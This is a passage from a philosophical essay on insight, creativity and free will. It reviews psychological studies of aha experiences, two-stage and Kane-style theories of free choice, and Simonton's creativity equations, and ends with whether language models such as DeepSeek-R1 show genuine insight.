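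The same region was also active when people first read the problem, and Jung-Beeman and colleagues stress that both kinds of solution rely on a largely shared network, so the finding does not identify a part of the brain devoted to insight. The unconscious work also begins before the burst. They cite earlier experiments in which people who had not yet solved a problem read its solution word faster than an unrelated word, as if part of the answer were already active.

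Attempts to produce insight by stimulating the brain have had mixed results. The theory paper *Illumination Onset* (2026) reviews experiments in which fast rhythmic stimulation over the right temporal cortex led people to solve more verbal problems by insight. But *Anodal transcranial direct current stimulation of the right anterior temporal lobe* reports no significant effect from applying weak direct current to the front of the right temporal lobe.

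### Whether the "aha" is a good guide

Poincaré felt certain on the omnibus and turned out to be right. On puzzles with one correct answer, people are also right more often when they attribute their answer to insight than when they attribute it to analysis. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* reports results from more than 400 people on three kinds of word puzzle. On three-word problems like *pine, crab, sauce*, 63% of the insight answers were correct, against 38% of the analysis answers. On the other two, the figures were 38% against 19%, and 63% against 34%.

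*Normative Data for 84 UK English Rebus Puzzles* describes a proposal by Carola Salvi and colleagues that may explain part of this advantage in accuracy. They suggest that insight produces a whole answer or none, whereas someone working step by step can submit a half-finished guess when time is short. It is also unclear whether arriving suddenly makes an answer more reliable or whether being right produces the aha feeling. In *Insight Is Not in the Problem*, aha experiences were associated with correct answers even on problems that researchers class as not needing insight.

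People can also misattribute the feeling of insight. *The dark side of Eureka* (Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which 300 people saw statements together with an anagram. They rated a statement as more likely to be true when they had solved its anagram, even if the statement was false, and the effect was strongest when they reported an aha moment.

A larger study by Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022), *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, used claims that nobody can easily check. One of them was "Free will is a powerful ____", with the scrambled word "oinliusl" underneath. After unscrambling "illusion", or running out of time, people rated the completed claim from 1 (definitely false) to 12 (definitely true). In the first sample, claims averaged 7.21 when people reported an aha moment and 6.35 when they did not, and a second sample gave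 almost the same gap. The difference remained when the researchers counted only correctly solved anagrams. In a further experiment, a ten-second delay between the anagram and the claim removed the effect.

These shifts are small, and solving an anagram does not turn anyone into a free-will sceptic. But unscrambling a word gives no reason to believe the sentence that contains it, so some of the conviction that comes with an insight can be unrelated to the idea's merits. The feeling is still somewhat related to whether an answer is correct. *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming* describes experiments that reliably led people to wrong answers accompanied by an aha experience, and those false insights felt weaker than true ones.

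How far people can trust an aha feeling seems to depend on the kind of problem. In *The Aha! Glow*, McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues (2026) reanalysed diaries in which 53 professional writers and 45 physicists recorded their most creative idea each day for two weeks and rated it from 1 to 7. Six months later, they rated the same ideas again. The writers' ratings of their aha ideas had fallen from 5.07 to 4.59, while the physicists' had risen from 3.98 to 4.45. Ratings of ideas without an aha rose slightly in both groups. Writers and physicists differ in many other ways, so the researchers also gave 100 people both kinds of task in the laboratory. When people invented unusual uses for objects such as a brick, the strength of the aha predicted their own opinion of an idea far better than it predicted independent judges' opinions.

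The recovery-room idea mixes the two kinds. The doctor can check whether the monitors work, but she can less easily check whether it is fair to move A a day after surgery, so her feeling of certainty about the fairness deserves less trust.

### A special process or ordinary problem solving

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether insight has a mechanism of its own. According to the *special-process* theory, a person who is stuck restructures the problem unconsciously, and only the result reaches consciousness. According to the *business-as-usual* theory, she searches her memory for similar problems, tries what she finds, learns from the failure and analyses the problem again, as she would with any other problem. On this view, the aha is a feeling that accompanies some solutions and does not show that she reached them differently.

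Some influential evidence that insight involves a special process comes from studies of thinking aloud. Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks found that putting thoughts into words hurt performance on insight problems but not on others, and argued that insight relies on processes people cannot report. Gilhooly and colleagues replied that most of the insight problems were spatial and most of the others verbal. When they separated insight from problem type, talking interfered more with spatial problems than with verbal ones, whether or not the problems needed insight.

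Salmon-Mordekovich and Leikin (2023), in *Insight problem solving is not that special*, examined this dispute by having 115 students solve verbal and spatial problems, some requiring insight and some not. The students worked in silence, while counting aloud, or while tapping a pattern on a keyboard. Counting keeps people from talking to themselves silently, so it should interfere with step-by-step reasoning but not with insight. It did not interfere with insight problems, but it did not interfere with spatial problems that needed no insight either. Students who were good at analogies, and at finding the single right answer to a question, did better on both insight and non-insight problems. A talent for producing many unusual ideas helped little. Salmon-Mordekovich and Leikin conclude that people usually solve insight problems by ordinary analysis and only rarely in the way the special-process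 theory describes.

That compromise also fits the brain recordings, which show a difference of emphasis within a shared network. But correlations between test scores are only indirect evidence about mechanism, and a process that is rare in an hour of laboratory testing could still produce some of the ideas people care about most. If the business-as-usual theory is mostly right, premise 2 of the sceptical argument becomes somewhat less convincing, because there is no separate faculty of insight for a machine to lack. Neither theory makes the arrival of an idea voluntary, though, since even an ordinary memory search can turn up an answer the searcher did not expect.

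### Ideas that merely arrive

In *Creative Agency* (2012), McKinlay imagines a caver who finds a limestone figure that looks exactly like Michelangelo's *David*. Rainwater carved it, so few people would call it creative, just as few would call a snowflake creative. But if ideas come to people without their doing anything, it is hard to say what Michelangelo contributed to his *David* apart from the chiselling.

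The free-will sceptic Galen Strawson thinks most thoughts come to people in this way. In his essay *Mental Ballistics* (2003), he allows that thinking involves some action, since people can set their minds to a problem and bring their attention back when it strays. After that, they have to wait and see what comes. To call up a particular thought on purpose, they would need to have it in mind already, and then there would be nothing left to call up.

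According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Maria Kronfeldner makes a related argument that creativity requires spontaneity. If a person could foresee the result at the start, she would not need a process to reach it. Anyone who also thinks creativity requires agency has to explain how a person can actively produce something she could not have intended.

### Credit for the work beforehand

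One explanation appeals to what the agent did earlier. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid the crash when it happens, but he is responsible for it because he chose to drink and drive. Poincaré could likewise deserve credit for the idea that came to him on the omnibus because he had put in two weeks of work.

McKinlay accepts that preparation is something people do but argues that it does not make them responsible for the specific idea that results. A drunk driver should expect something like a crash, but Poincaré had no inkling of the link with non-Euclidean geometry and had begun by trying to prove that his functions did not exist. Two doctors might also work equally hard on the same wards for ten years and only one of them think of the recovery room, in which case preparation cannot explain why she deserves more credit than her colleague.

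It explains blame better. If a doctor never bothered to learn what equipment the hospital has, she is at fault for failing to think of the recovery room, because such failures are a foreseeable result of not knowing.

Preparation can make an agent responsible only if the agent did some of the preparing itself, with a rough idea of what it was for. If engineers chose everything the bed system learned from, most of the credit goes to them. A system like Voyager, which picks its own tasks and keeps the programs that work, has a somewhat better claim to credit. These systems differ from people in degree, since the doctor did not choose her primary school or write the medical syllabus either.

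### Trained attention and control of the process

A doctor who knows her hospital well notices different things than a visitor does. Stokes compares this to learning to tell ravens from crows. A beginner has to look for the longer beak and the wedge-shaped tail, but after enough practice she simply sees a raven. This kind of skill frees working memory, which leaves more room for imagination.

Stokes also draws on Peter Carruthers to explain how practice and goals could influence an idea that comes unexpectedly. On Carruthers's account, while the mind wanders, a network in the brain checks passing memories and fragments of thought against the person's standing goals and values. If a memory or fragment seems relevant, it attracts attention and enters working memory, where she experiences it as a sudden idea. The wandering is partly random, but what she notices depends on what she cares about.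 This would explain why a doctor who is worried about A and B notices the empty recovery room, while the man who has come to mend the lights does not.

According to McKinlay, Berys Gaut holds more generally that creativity is an exercise of agency when the process is sensitive to reasons. A painter can work this way by dropping what does not work and following up what does, without a detailed plan or knowing how the picture will end. Livingston (2009), in *Poincaré's 'delicate sieve'*, cites Van Gogh, who said that an expressive picture had taken form in his mind before he began to draw, but that anything worthwhile in it was there through "real intention and purpose".

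Strawson could accept nearly all of this. Directing attention and keeping at a problem are among the few mental actions he recognises, and he would add that a brain network, not the doctor, checks fragments for relevance. That last claim seems too strict. A tennis player does not decide when to contract each muscle, but we still credit her with the stroke because she trained the movement and it serves her aim. If the doctor's sense of what is relevant also comes from her training and serves her concern for the patients, we can reasonably treat it as hers.

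An agent of this kind would need standing goals that affect what it notices, some ability to direct its attention, and a way to learn from the results. None of this obviously rules out a machine. But the bed system's concern for both patients would have to make the recovery room stand out from the thousands of other room assignments it produced. The system would also need to be able to look elsewhere when the obvious options were bad.

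### Insight as a judgement

McKinlay thinks these accounts locate the agent's activity in the wrong place. On his view, the moment of insight is itself a judgement that the idea coming to mind answers the question at hand, so the person does not first receive the idea passively and then do something with it.

The proposal depends on a kind of activity that is not voluntary. Suppose somebody offers the doctor a hundred pounds to believe that the recovery room is empty. She cannot form the belief for the money, because she can only form it by considering whether the room is empty. Pamela Hieronymi argues that this does not make belief passive. A belief embodies the person's answer to a question, so one can ask for her reasons and criticise her if they are bad, whereas it makes no sense to ask for her reasons for having a headache. Richard Moran similarly distinguishes making up one's mind from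 finding out what is in it. A patient who infers from her therapist's remarks that she must resent her brother has learned a fact about herself, but she has not yet considered whether he deserves her resentment.

The experience of insight gives the proposal some support. *On the temporality of creative insight* (Cosmelli and Preiss, 2014) describes this experience as filling a gap that the person already felt. A doctor might think of the recovery room on any evening without having an insight. The thought becomes an insight when she takes it as the answer to where both patients can sleep.

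People can answer for an idea without knowing where it came from, so Maier's experiment doesn't undermine this view. His subjects were wrong about what had given them the idea, which was the sight of the swaying string. But their reason for thinking the solution would work was that a swinging string comes within reach, and they understood that perfectly well.

The anagram experiments are harder to reconcile with McKinlay's view. If unscrambling "illusion" makes a claim about free will seem truer, then a claim can feel right because of something that is not a reason to believe it. McKinlay could answer that a bad judgement is still a judgement, and that we can criticise it because it ought to have followed reasons. That answer is fair as long as the person can correct herself, as the writers did when they rated their ideas lower six months later.

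The account also has a gap. If a porter tells the doctor about the recovery room, she may judge just as quickly, and for the same reasons, that it solves the problem. She then deserves credit for recognising a good answer but not for having the insight. So when the idea is her own, she must contribute more than the judgement, and this probably includes the trained attention that brought the idea to mind.

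McKinlay also sets aside whether the person could have thought otherwise given the same starting conditions, and adopts the compatibilist view that agency consists in responding to reasons. Libertarians will not find this sufficient. For a compatibilist, an artificial agent could have an insight of its own if it had a question, accepted an idea as the answer because of features that made it a good answer, and gave the idea up when those features were missing. A system that reported an insight whenever its internal score jumped would not qualify unless the jump depended on such features.

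### Ordinary thoughts arrive too

Strawson's view applies to far more than insight. One of Metcalfe and Wiebe's algebra problems was to multiply (2*x* + *y*) by (3*x* − *y*). When a student sets out to do this, 6*x*² comes to mind. She does not pick it from a list or decide to think it before she thinks it. Her warmth ratings rise because she knows the procedure and can tell how much of it is left, but each line still has to occur to her.

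The considerations for and against an option have to occur to us, just as a new option does. So if thoughts that merely occur to us cannot be part of a free choice, weighing two listed options is no freer than finding a third. Strawson can accept this conclusion. But anyone who thinks ordinary deliberation is sometimes free has to allow that free thinking includes thoughts nobody summoned, so the suddenness of an insight is no special obstacle to freedom. By the same reasoning, the bed system's choice is not less free than the doctor's just because the system does not direct the process that produces its proposals.

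So insight also adds less to a choice's freedom than premise 1 suggests. Suppose two doctors both think of the recovery room while waiting for coffee. One moves A immediately because the idea feels right. The other rings the nurse, asks what would happen if A's blood pressure fell in the night, and is ready to drop the plan. Neither chose to have the idea, but the second has more control over what comes of it.

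## Producing options and then choosing among them

When the doctor rings the nurse before moving A, she has had an idea that she did not choose to have, and she has decided, for reasons, what to do with it. Two-stage theories of free will hold that free choice in general works this way. A person first produces possible courses of action, through a process that she does not fully control and that may involve chance. She then selects one in light of her beliefs and values. Chance seems to ruin control when it settles the decision itself, but it might do no harm if it only affects which options she has. The structure also looks easy to build, since many computer programs generate candidates and keep the one with the highest score.

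### From James to Doyle

The astrophysicist Robert Doyle, a prominent advocate of the theory, credits it to William James. In 1880 James wrote that new ideas start out as "random images, fancies, accidental out-births of spontaneous variation" in the brain. In 1884 he told students at Harvard Divinity School that he might walk home along Divinity Avenue or Oxford Street, and that which one he took was a matter of chance. *The Two-Stage Model to the Problem of Free Will* (Doyle, 2013) combines the two texts, so that chance supplies the possibilities and James's will picks one.

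The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton disagrees in *Creative Thoughts as Acts of Free Will* (2013). He accepts that the earlier text contains a two-stage theory, but says it is a theory of creativity. In the walk home, James knows both streets from the start and chance picks between them, so chance enters at the wrong stage, in choosing an option instead of producing it. Simonton seems right about the example, since James mentions no reason for preferring either street.

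Poincaré described the two stages more clearly, though he was writing about mathematics. He supposed that ideas combine automatically below consciousness, in a disorder he hesitantly called "liberty", and that only the interesting combinations reach the conscious mind, which then checks them. The poet Paul Valéry said more simply that it takes two to invent anything, one who makes up combinations and one who recognises what is important in them.

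Dennett, in *On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want* (1978), built a model of decision-making on Valéry's remark. In his example, Jones has a week to choose between jobs at the University of Chicago and Swarthmore. Something in her, which Dennett calls a consideration-generator, brings up points such as the salaries, the students and the teaching load. Chance may partly determine which points come up. Suppose six occur to her, together they favour Swarthmore, and she accepts that job. Then a seventh occurs to her, and she realises that it would have made her choose Chicago. Someone who knew all her settled beliefs and preferences could not have predicted her choice, yet either choice would have made sense afterwards.

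Dennett argues that if a libertarian wants chance anywhere, it has to be in the production of options. It would be "insane" to hope that after a person had worked out the best thing to do, chance would determine whether they did it. The model also leaves room for moral education, which can make some considerations more likely to come to mind without guaranteeing that they will. And it explains why people feel that their decisions are their own. A schoolgirl who constructs a proof in geometry can call it her own in a stronger sense than she can a long division, even if thousands of children have found the same proof before her.

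Jones's generator, however, supplies only considerations, and she has the same two options throughout. The doctor's case needs a generator that can also supply a new option, and Doyle's version of the theory includes one.

Doyle thinks earlier versions failed because they relied on a single quantum event, which would have to happen at the right place and moment in the brain to help. He proposes instead that the brain is always noisy, but averages the noise out when it makes a decision and lets it through when it needs ideas. If none of the ideas is good enough, the person can think again. The evidence for this switching is thin. Doyle points out that the eye can detect a single photon and the nose a single molecule, which shows how sensitive the sense organs are, but not whether deliberation draws on noise when it needs to.

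Alfred Mele's 1995 version requires less. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will*, Mele allows a person's judgement about what is best to completely determine her decision. He requires only that nothing determined in advance which of certain beliefs would come to mind as she deliberated. He argues that this is enough to ensure that no set of conditions outside her guaranteed the decision beforehand.

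### Kane and the torn decision

Robert Kane thinks two-stage theories are part of the truth about free will but do not go far enough. In *Libertarianism*, Kane (2009) argues that a free agent must have the power to be the ultimate originator of at least some of her own ends. *Two-Stage Models for Free Will*, a page on Doyle's website The Information Philosopher, quotes a personal communication in which Kane objects that the person does not control the chance part of the two-stage process, and that this part, together with other factors, then determines the rest. So at the time of choice she controls none of the factors that settle what she does.

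Kane therefore puts the indeterminism in the decision itself, though only in some decisions. In his example, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees somebody being assaulted in an alley. She has strong moral reasons to stop, but her ambition gives her strong reasons to keep walking. Kane suggests that a conflict like this stirs up chaos in the brain, making it sensitive to tiny undetermined events in the neurons, so that the past does not determine what she will choose. Whichever way she decides, she does so for her own reasons and helps to form her own character. Kane calls such choices *self-forming*. Her later choices can be free even if her character determines them, provided that she formed that character partly through self-forming choices.

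### Luck in both places

James imagined leaving a lecture hall and walking down one street, then having the powers that govern the universe erase those ten minutes and return him to the door, where, with everything else the same, he took the other street. He wanted to show that nobody watching could say which walk had been impossible. The standard objection to Kane can be put the same way. Suppose the businesswoman stops to help, but when the world is rewound to the moment before she decides, she walks on. She is the same in both runs up to that moment, so nothing about her seems to explain why she acts differently. The difference looks like luck, and if it is only luck, it is hard to see how she can be responsible for it.

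Kane has replied that the businesswoman is trying to do both things at once. A man who hits a glass tabletop to break it may well be responsible for breaking it, even if it was undetermined whether the glass would break, because he succeeded at what he was trying to do. The businesswoman likewise succeeds at something she was trying to do, whichever option she chooses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two difficulties for this reply. First, it does not seem rational to try to make two choices that obviously exclude each other. Second, the man breaks the table freely only if he was free in trying to break it, so Kane still has to explain what makes the businesswoman's efforts free.

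Another reply is that her reasons do explain what she did. Concern for the victim raised the probability that she would stop, and when she stopped, it was the cause. This seems correct, but it doesn't answer the objector's question, which was why she stopped on one run and walked on in the other when her concern was equally strong in both. The dispute continues. Fiorello (2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of Ottawa, builds on Kane's self-forming choices to undercut the objection.

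The two-stage theory also involves luck, but at an earlier point. Two evenings could be identical until the doctor goes for her coffee. On one, she thinks of the recovery room and both patients get beds, while on the other she doesn't think of it and turns B away. Doyle reports that Mele later compared the undetermined stage of his own model to a roulette wheel in the head, and in the end did not endorse the model.

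The worry can also be stated more formally. It was not up to the doctor whether the recovery room would come to mind or, given her values, whether she would choose it if it did. Many who think that determinism rules out free will accept the principle that if neither of these things was up to her, then her choice was not up to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that defenders of the two-stage theory apparently have to reject this principle, which makes it unclear why they think determinism is a threat at all.

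Luck in one's options does seem less damaging than luck in one's decision. The doctor is lucky that the recovery room is empty this evening, but nobody thinks this makes her choice less her own. Even if she was also lucky to think of the room, she can still weigh it against the alternatives and reject it if the nurse has gone home. She may also have made the idea more likely to occur to her by learning her way around the hospital. Mele makes a similar point about cases like Kane's. People's past choices affect how probable their present ones are, so responsibility can build up from small early choices, such as a little boy's decision not to snatch his sister's toy.

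But this only helps people who are satisfied if the doctor's decision follows from the ideas and values she has at the time, and compatibilists were already satisfied with that. A libertarian who wants the choice to stay open until the doctor makes it has to side with Kane and face the stronger form of the luck objection.

Doyle suggests that the businesswoman could look for other options, such as phoning for help on the way to her meeting or sending passers-by to the alley. This shows how a new option can change a moral conflict without resolving it in favour of either side. It does not answer Kane, though, since the businesswoman could be just as torn between phoning and stopping.

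### Simonton's equations

The two-stage theory of free will resembles an older theory of creativity. In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that creative thought works by *blind variation and selective retention*: people try out ideas without knowing which will work and keep the ones that do. Variation can be blind without being random. A radar beam, for example, sweeps the sky in a regular pattern but is blind because it covers every direction in turn, wherever the planes are. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, concedes that he used to equate blindness with randomness, which Campbell had not done, and that changes of this kind to Campbell's theory attracted much of the criticism of it.

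Campbell never defined creativity or blindness precisely. Simonton does so by giving every option three numbers between 0 and 1, each from the point of view of the person who is choosing:

- *p* is the initial probability that she will think of the option.
- *u* is the option's final usefulness. For a choice, this means how well it fits her character, values and desires when she decides.
- *v* is how much she knew about that usefulness beforehand.

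The creativity of an option is then

*c* = (1 − *p*) × *u* × (1 − *v*).

An option is creative if it was unlikely to come to mind, turns out to be useful, and is surprising because she did not know how useful it would be. If any of the three is missing altogether, its creativity is zero. *Sightedness*, the opposite of blindness, is

*s* = *p* × *u* × *v*.

An option is highly sighted if it is useful, comes to mind at once, and does so because the person choosing already knows it is useful. The sightedness of the whole set of options, *S*, is the mean of each option's sightedness, *s*, and its blindness is 1 − *S*.

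Here are the equations applied to the hospital bed, with invented values for *p*, *u* and *v*. Other plausible guesses would give other results.

| Option | *p* | *u* | *v* | Creativity *c* | Sightedness *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.024 | 0.144 |
| Turn B away | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.026 | 0.056 |
| Use the recovery room | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.0045 |

For the recovery room, *c* is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.77, roughly thirty times the figure for either listed option. The mean sightedness *S* is about 0.07, so the blindness of the set is about 0.93.

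Simonton treats blindness as a measure of how free the choice is. If the doctor already knew which option would win, then in his view the choosing stage would only confirm the result of the generating stage. Freedom therefore comes in degrees, and it tends to increase when there are more options or when they are more evenly matched. Simonton also holds that creative acts are always free, although most free choices, such as picking a dish from a menu, are not creative. When he ran a simulation with randomly chosen values of *p*, *u* and *v*, the most creative options were at the blind end of the scale, but so were many useless ones. The theory therefore needs a second stage, in which the person sorts the good options from the bad.

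In the bed example, thinking of the recovery room greatly increases the doctor's creativity but increases her freedom only from 0.90 to 0.93. Without it, the two remaining options have a mean sightedness of 0.10 and so a blindness of 0.90. They count as very blind mainly because they are bad, even though she knows a good deal about both. A low *u* reduces *s* just as ignorance does, so an option that always comes to mind first and that she knows to be worthless would be perfectly blind. Simonton says that a rational person would never produce such an option, but people produce them fairly often, especially when they are tired.

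### Whether not knowing can make a choice free

A colleague offers the doctor money to move his aunt up the waiting list. Refusing is the only response that occurs to her, it is right by her own values, and she knows this at once, so *p*, *u* and *v* are all 1. Her refusal therefore scores 0 for creativity and 1 for sightedness. Since it is the only option in the set, *S* is also 1 and blindness is 0, which means she has the least possible freedom by Simonton's measure.

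Simonton accepts this result for a similar case. One student has dreamed of the stage since childhood and puts down "Dramatic Art" as his subject without considering any other. Another reads an alphabetical list of a hundred subjects, knowing nothing about them, and discovers to her surprise that she wants to study ecological management. Simonton says that she is freer than the would-be actor, who has made no real free choice.

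Some people may agree with Simonton's theory about the actor, who has perhaps never asked himself what else he could do, but it is much harder to agree about the doctor. Many people would call her refusal a model of free moral action, for the same reason that they admire Luther. Dennett, whose model inspired part of the theory, says that some decisions are so obvious that no one would claim any special creativity in making them, yet people still claim complete responsibility for them. A defender of Simonton could reply that the refusal is admirable but unfree, or, as Kane might say, that the doctor's freedom lies in the earlier choices that gave her these values. But the equations don't include earlier choices, so a doctor whose values came from years of reflection would get the same score as one whose values came from a hypnotist.

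Experience creates a similar problem. Suppose that another doctor has used the recovery room many times, so that *p*, *u* and *v* for that option are all 0.9. Its creativity falls to 0.009, which is reasonable, since she is not discovering anything. But its sightedness rises from 0.0045 to 0.729. She moves the same patient for the same reasons and understands the risks better, yet on this theory her choice is less free. Doyle's version of the theory leads him to the opposite conclusion, that an educated mind is freer because it can generate a wider range of options.

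Blindness does not guarantee freedom either. Suppose that kidnappers hold a gun to a locksmith's head and order her to open a vault that nobody has ever opened. She thinks of an improbable method, has no idea whether it will work, and tries it. It works perfectly. Her creativity is close to 1 and the method's sightedness is close to 0. Simonton would have to call this a very free act, because his equations have no term for the gun. They also have no term for how she selects, so she would score the same as somebody who had the same ideas and picked one by tossing a coin.

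Simonton is right that some ignorance gives a person something to deliberate about. If the doctor knew from the start exactly what every option was worth, she would not need to compare them. But her control depends on how she deals with her situation, not on the need to deliberate that it creates. Blindness seems to measure how open the question was when she began thinking about it, and it is a mistake to treat this as a measure of how freely she answered it.

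### A program that samples and scores

A programmer could write a very simple bed-assignment system in an afternoon. It would generate ten thousand room assignments at random, score each by how many patients had monitored beds and how many had to move, and print the best one. Sooner or later, one of the random assignments would use the recovery room.

This program has both stages. If Simonton's numbers can apply to it at all, it also scores very high for freedom, because it has no information about an assignment's worth before scoring it. Every *v* is 0, so *S* is 0 and the blindness is 1, higher than either doctor's score. Simonton calls *p*, *u* and *v* subjective, and one could deny that a program has a point of view for them to describe, but he also counts some discovery programs' searches as largely blind. If engineers trained the system on good bed plans, so that it proposed useful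 assignments more often and because they were useful, its freedom score would fall, yet few people would accept that it was less free than the system that guesses.

The two-stage structure is also common in nature. The bacterium *E. coli* tumbles to face a random direction, then swims forward if its sensors detect food ahead. Otherwise it tumbles again. Doyle calls this "behavioural freedom" and thinks that human free will evolved from it, mainly through changes in how organisms select. Animals that could learn began to select from experience. Some came to predict the consequences of their actions, and people can also reflect on their values. The afternoon program selects by a fixed formula and cannot evaluate whether that formula is good. If it discharged a frightened old man at midnight because this improved the score, it could not treat his fear or the late hour as a reason against the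 plan. It therefore meets the bare two-stage description but fails the test of responding to reasons that Fischer and Ravizza propose.

A more capable system could do better at the choosing stage. Dennett argues that much of people's sense of freedom comes from decisions about how to deliberate, such as when to stop thinking or which lines of inquiry to ignore. The program stops after ten thousand draws because someone set that limit. A system that kept looking because every plan so far was bad for a patient, and stopped when B's condition left no more time, would have some control over its own deliberation. The two-stage theory gives no reason to think that only a brain could do this.

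The program's random numbers are only *pseudo-random*. A computer usually starts from a number called a seed and applies a fixed rule to produce a sequence with no detectable pattern. The same seed always gives the same sequence. Dennett points out that his model works equally well with pseudo-random numbers. What comes to Jones's mind might depend on something as irrelevant as her breakfast, and her decision would be just as much hers as if it had depended on a quantum event. Doyle sees this as a retreat, made because Dennett could not see how a randomly timed quantum event would help with a decision. Dennett gives a simpler reason in his essay, that a designer who needs randomness needs only a sequence without a pattern.

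Doyle considers the difference essential because only real chance breaks the chain of causes that leads back to before the agent existed. But connecting a computer to a decaying nucleus, as in Menuge's example, would give the program's first stage as much real chance as Doyle finds in the brain, and it would not improve the scoring formula.

Kane's theory is harder for a machine to satisfy. The program could draw a random number to choose between two equally good plans, but it would not face the conflict that the businesswoman does. She cares about both the victim and her career, makes an effort on behalf of each, and takes responsibility for the result. A machine would need something that played the role of her concern, effort and responsibility before the source of its randomness mattered.

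Even someone who thinks determinism is harmless has a practical reason to worry about pseudo-randomness. Suppose a hospital manager wants patients to go home early. He tries different seeds on a copy of the system until he finds one for which it never generates the recovery room as an option, then installs that seed. He has not changed the system's goals or scoring, but he has made sure that it will discharge A. A colleague could similarly try to keep the doctor too busy to think of the recovery room, but he could not test his plan on a copy of her first.

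## What machines have shown of insight and creativity

The afternoon program's author decided which rooms it could shuffle and what counted as a good result, so one could argue that nothing in its output is its own, even a plan that uses the recovery room. Ada Lovelace made this complaint in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. Premise 3 of the sceptical argument descends from her remark.

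### Turing's reply and the Lovelace test

Alan Turing answered Ada Lovelace in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He responded to the charge that machines never do anything new by saying that nobody can be certain their own original work is not just the growth of a seed planted by a teacher. He also rejected the charge that machines never surprise anyone, saying that they often surprised him, mostly because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He expected critics to reply that such surprise comes from a creative act in the person who is surprised and is no credit to the machine, but he thought the same would be true of surprise at a book or another person.

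The reply about teaching is the better one, because a machine can surprise people without being original. A pocket calculator, for example, can surprise someone who has done the sum wrong.

In 2001 Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed a harder standard, the Lovelace test. A machine passes if it produces something and its designers cannot explain how, even with everything they know about how they built it. The machine must also be able to repeat the process, which rules out hardware faults. Bringsjord and Ferrucci had written Brutus, a program that composed short stories about betrayal. Brutus fails the test because they could explain how it put its stories together.

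Whether a language model passes the test depends on what counts as an explanation. Designers choose a model's architecture and training method, but training then sets billions of numbers that nobody chose individually, so the designers often cannot explain why the model wrote one sentence and not another. If an explanation has to be in terms of ideas, current models routinely pass, on dull outputs as well as good ones, but if a record of the arithmetic is enough, no computer will ever pass. Under either standard, the test measures what the designers understand, and they might come to understand more without any change in the machine.

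### Combining, exploring and transforming

Boden approaches the matter through the process that generates a new idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the three kinds of creativity she distinguishes:

- *Combinatorial* creativity joins old ideas in a new way, as when Niels Bohr compared the atom to the solar system.
- *Exploratory* creativity works within a conceptual space, which is Boden's term for a set of basic elements and the rules for putting them together. Chess is such a space, and so is English grammar, which Dickens was exploring when he heaped adjectives on Scrooge.
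- *Transformational* creativity changes the rules, and so produces something that was impossible before. Schoenberg dropped the rule that a piece of music must begin and end in the same key, and Lobachevsky dropped Euclid's fifth axiom.

Boden argues that programs can capture both the elements and the rules of a conceptual space, and that computers can therefore be creative.

Menuge's complaint that AI systems only recombine what people have made implies that their creativity is only combinatorial. It can be hard to tell whether someone has explored a conceptual space or transformed it, because the answer depends on how the space is defined. When the doctor counted a room that is not on a ward, she changed the rules if the space was the list of ward beds, but only explored it if the space was every room in the hospital. A fair comparison has to use the rules that people in the field were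 actually following. If a language model's space is defined as all possible strings of text, the model can never transform it, but by that standard Schoenberg was only exploring the notes on a piano.

Even a clear case of transformation would show only that the *output* was creative. It would not show that the machine used insight, because a long enough search can produce the same output. Nor would it show creative agency, meaning that the output came from the machine's own activity as an agent. Most of the evidence since 2025 bears on only one of the three: creative output, insight or creative agency.

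### Models that write "wait"

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a language model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, that seemed to have insights. The company had trained it by rewarding correct answers, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. In what DeepSeek called an "aha moment", the model would write something like "Wait... let's re-evaluate" partway through a maths problem, abandon its approach, and sometimes reach the right answer.

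d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, tested whether such moments do any good. They trained small models by a similar method on cryptic crossword clues, maths problems, and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars about to free one of them from a crowded grid. Every 50 training steps they took a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and had it attempt each test problem eight times at each of several temperatures. Hundreds of these evaluations gave them more than a million reasoning traces, which are the texts a model writes before its answer. Another model, GPT-4o, marked the traces that changed strategy partway, and its marks agreed well with those of human readers.

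On their definition, a checkpoint has an "aha" on a problem only if three things are true:

1. Every earlier checkpoint mostly failed the problem.
2. Earlier checkpoints rarely changed strategy on it.
3. At this checkpoint, traces that change strategy are right more often than traces in general.

Their detector flagged 1.79% of samples. Changes of strategy, helpful or not, appeared in 6.31% of traces and did not become more common as training went on. Accuracy was usually lower when they occurred.

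| Model and task | Traces that change strategy | Accuracy without a change | Accuracy with a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, maths | 2.7% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, maths | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| GPT-4o, maths | 2.5% | 65.8% | 33.8% |
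| DeepSeek-R1, maths | 5.0% | 54.3% | 20.4% |

For the smallest model, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro give an overall accuracy of 2.57% with a change of strategy and 16.44% without one. These figures exaggerate the difference, because more than four-fifths of the changes came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved with or without a change. In the more informative maths results, attempts with a change of strategy were still about 8 percentage points less likely to be right than other attempts at the same problem. Crossword attempts with a change were right twice as often as those without, but there were few of them, and the advantage was not statistically significant when attempts at the same clue were compared.

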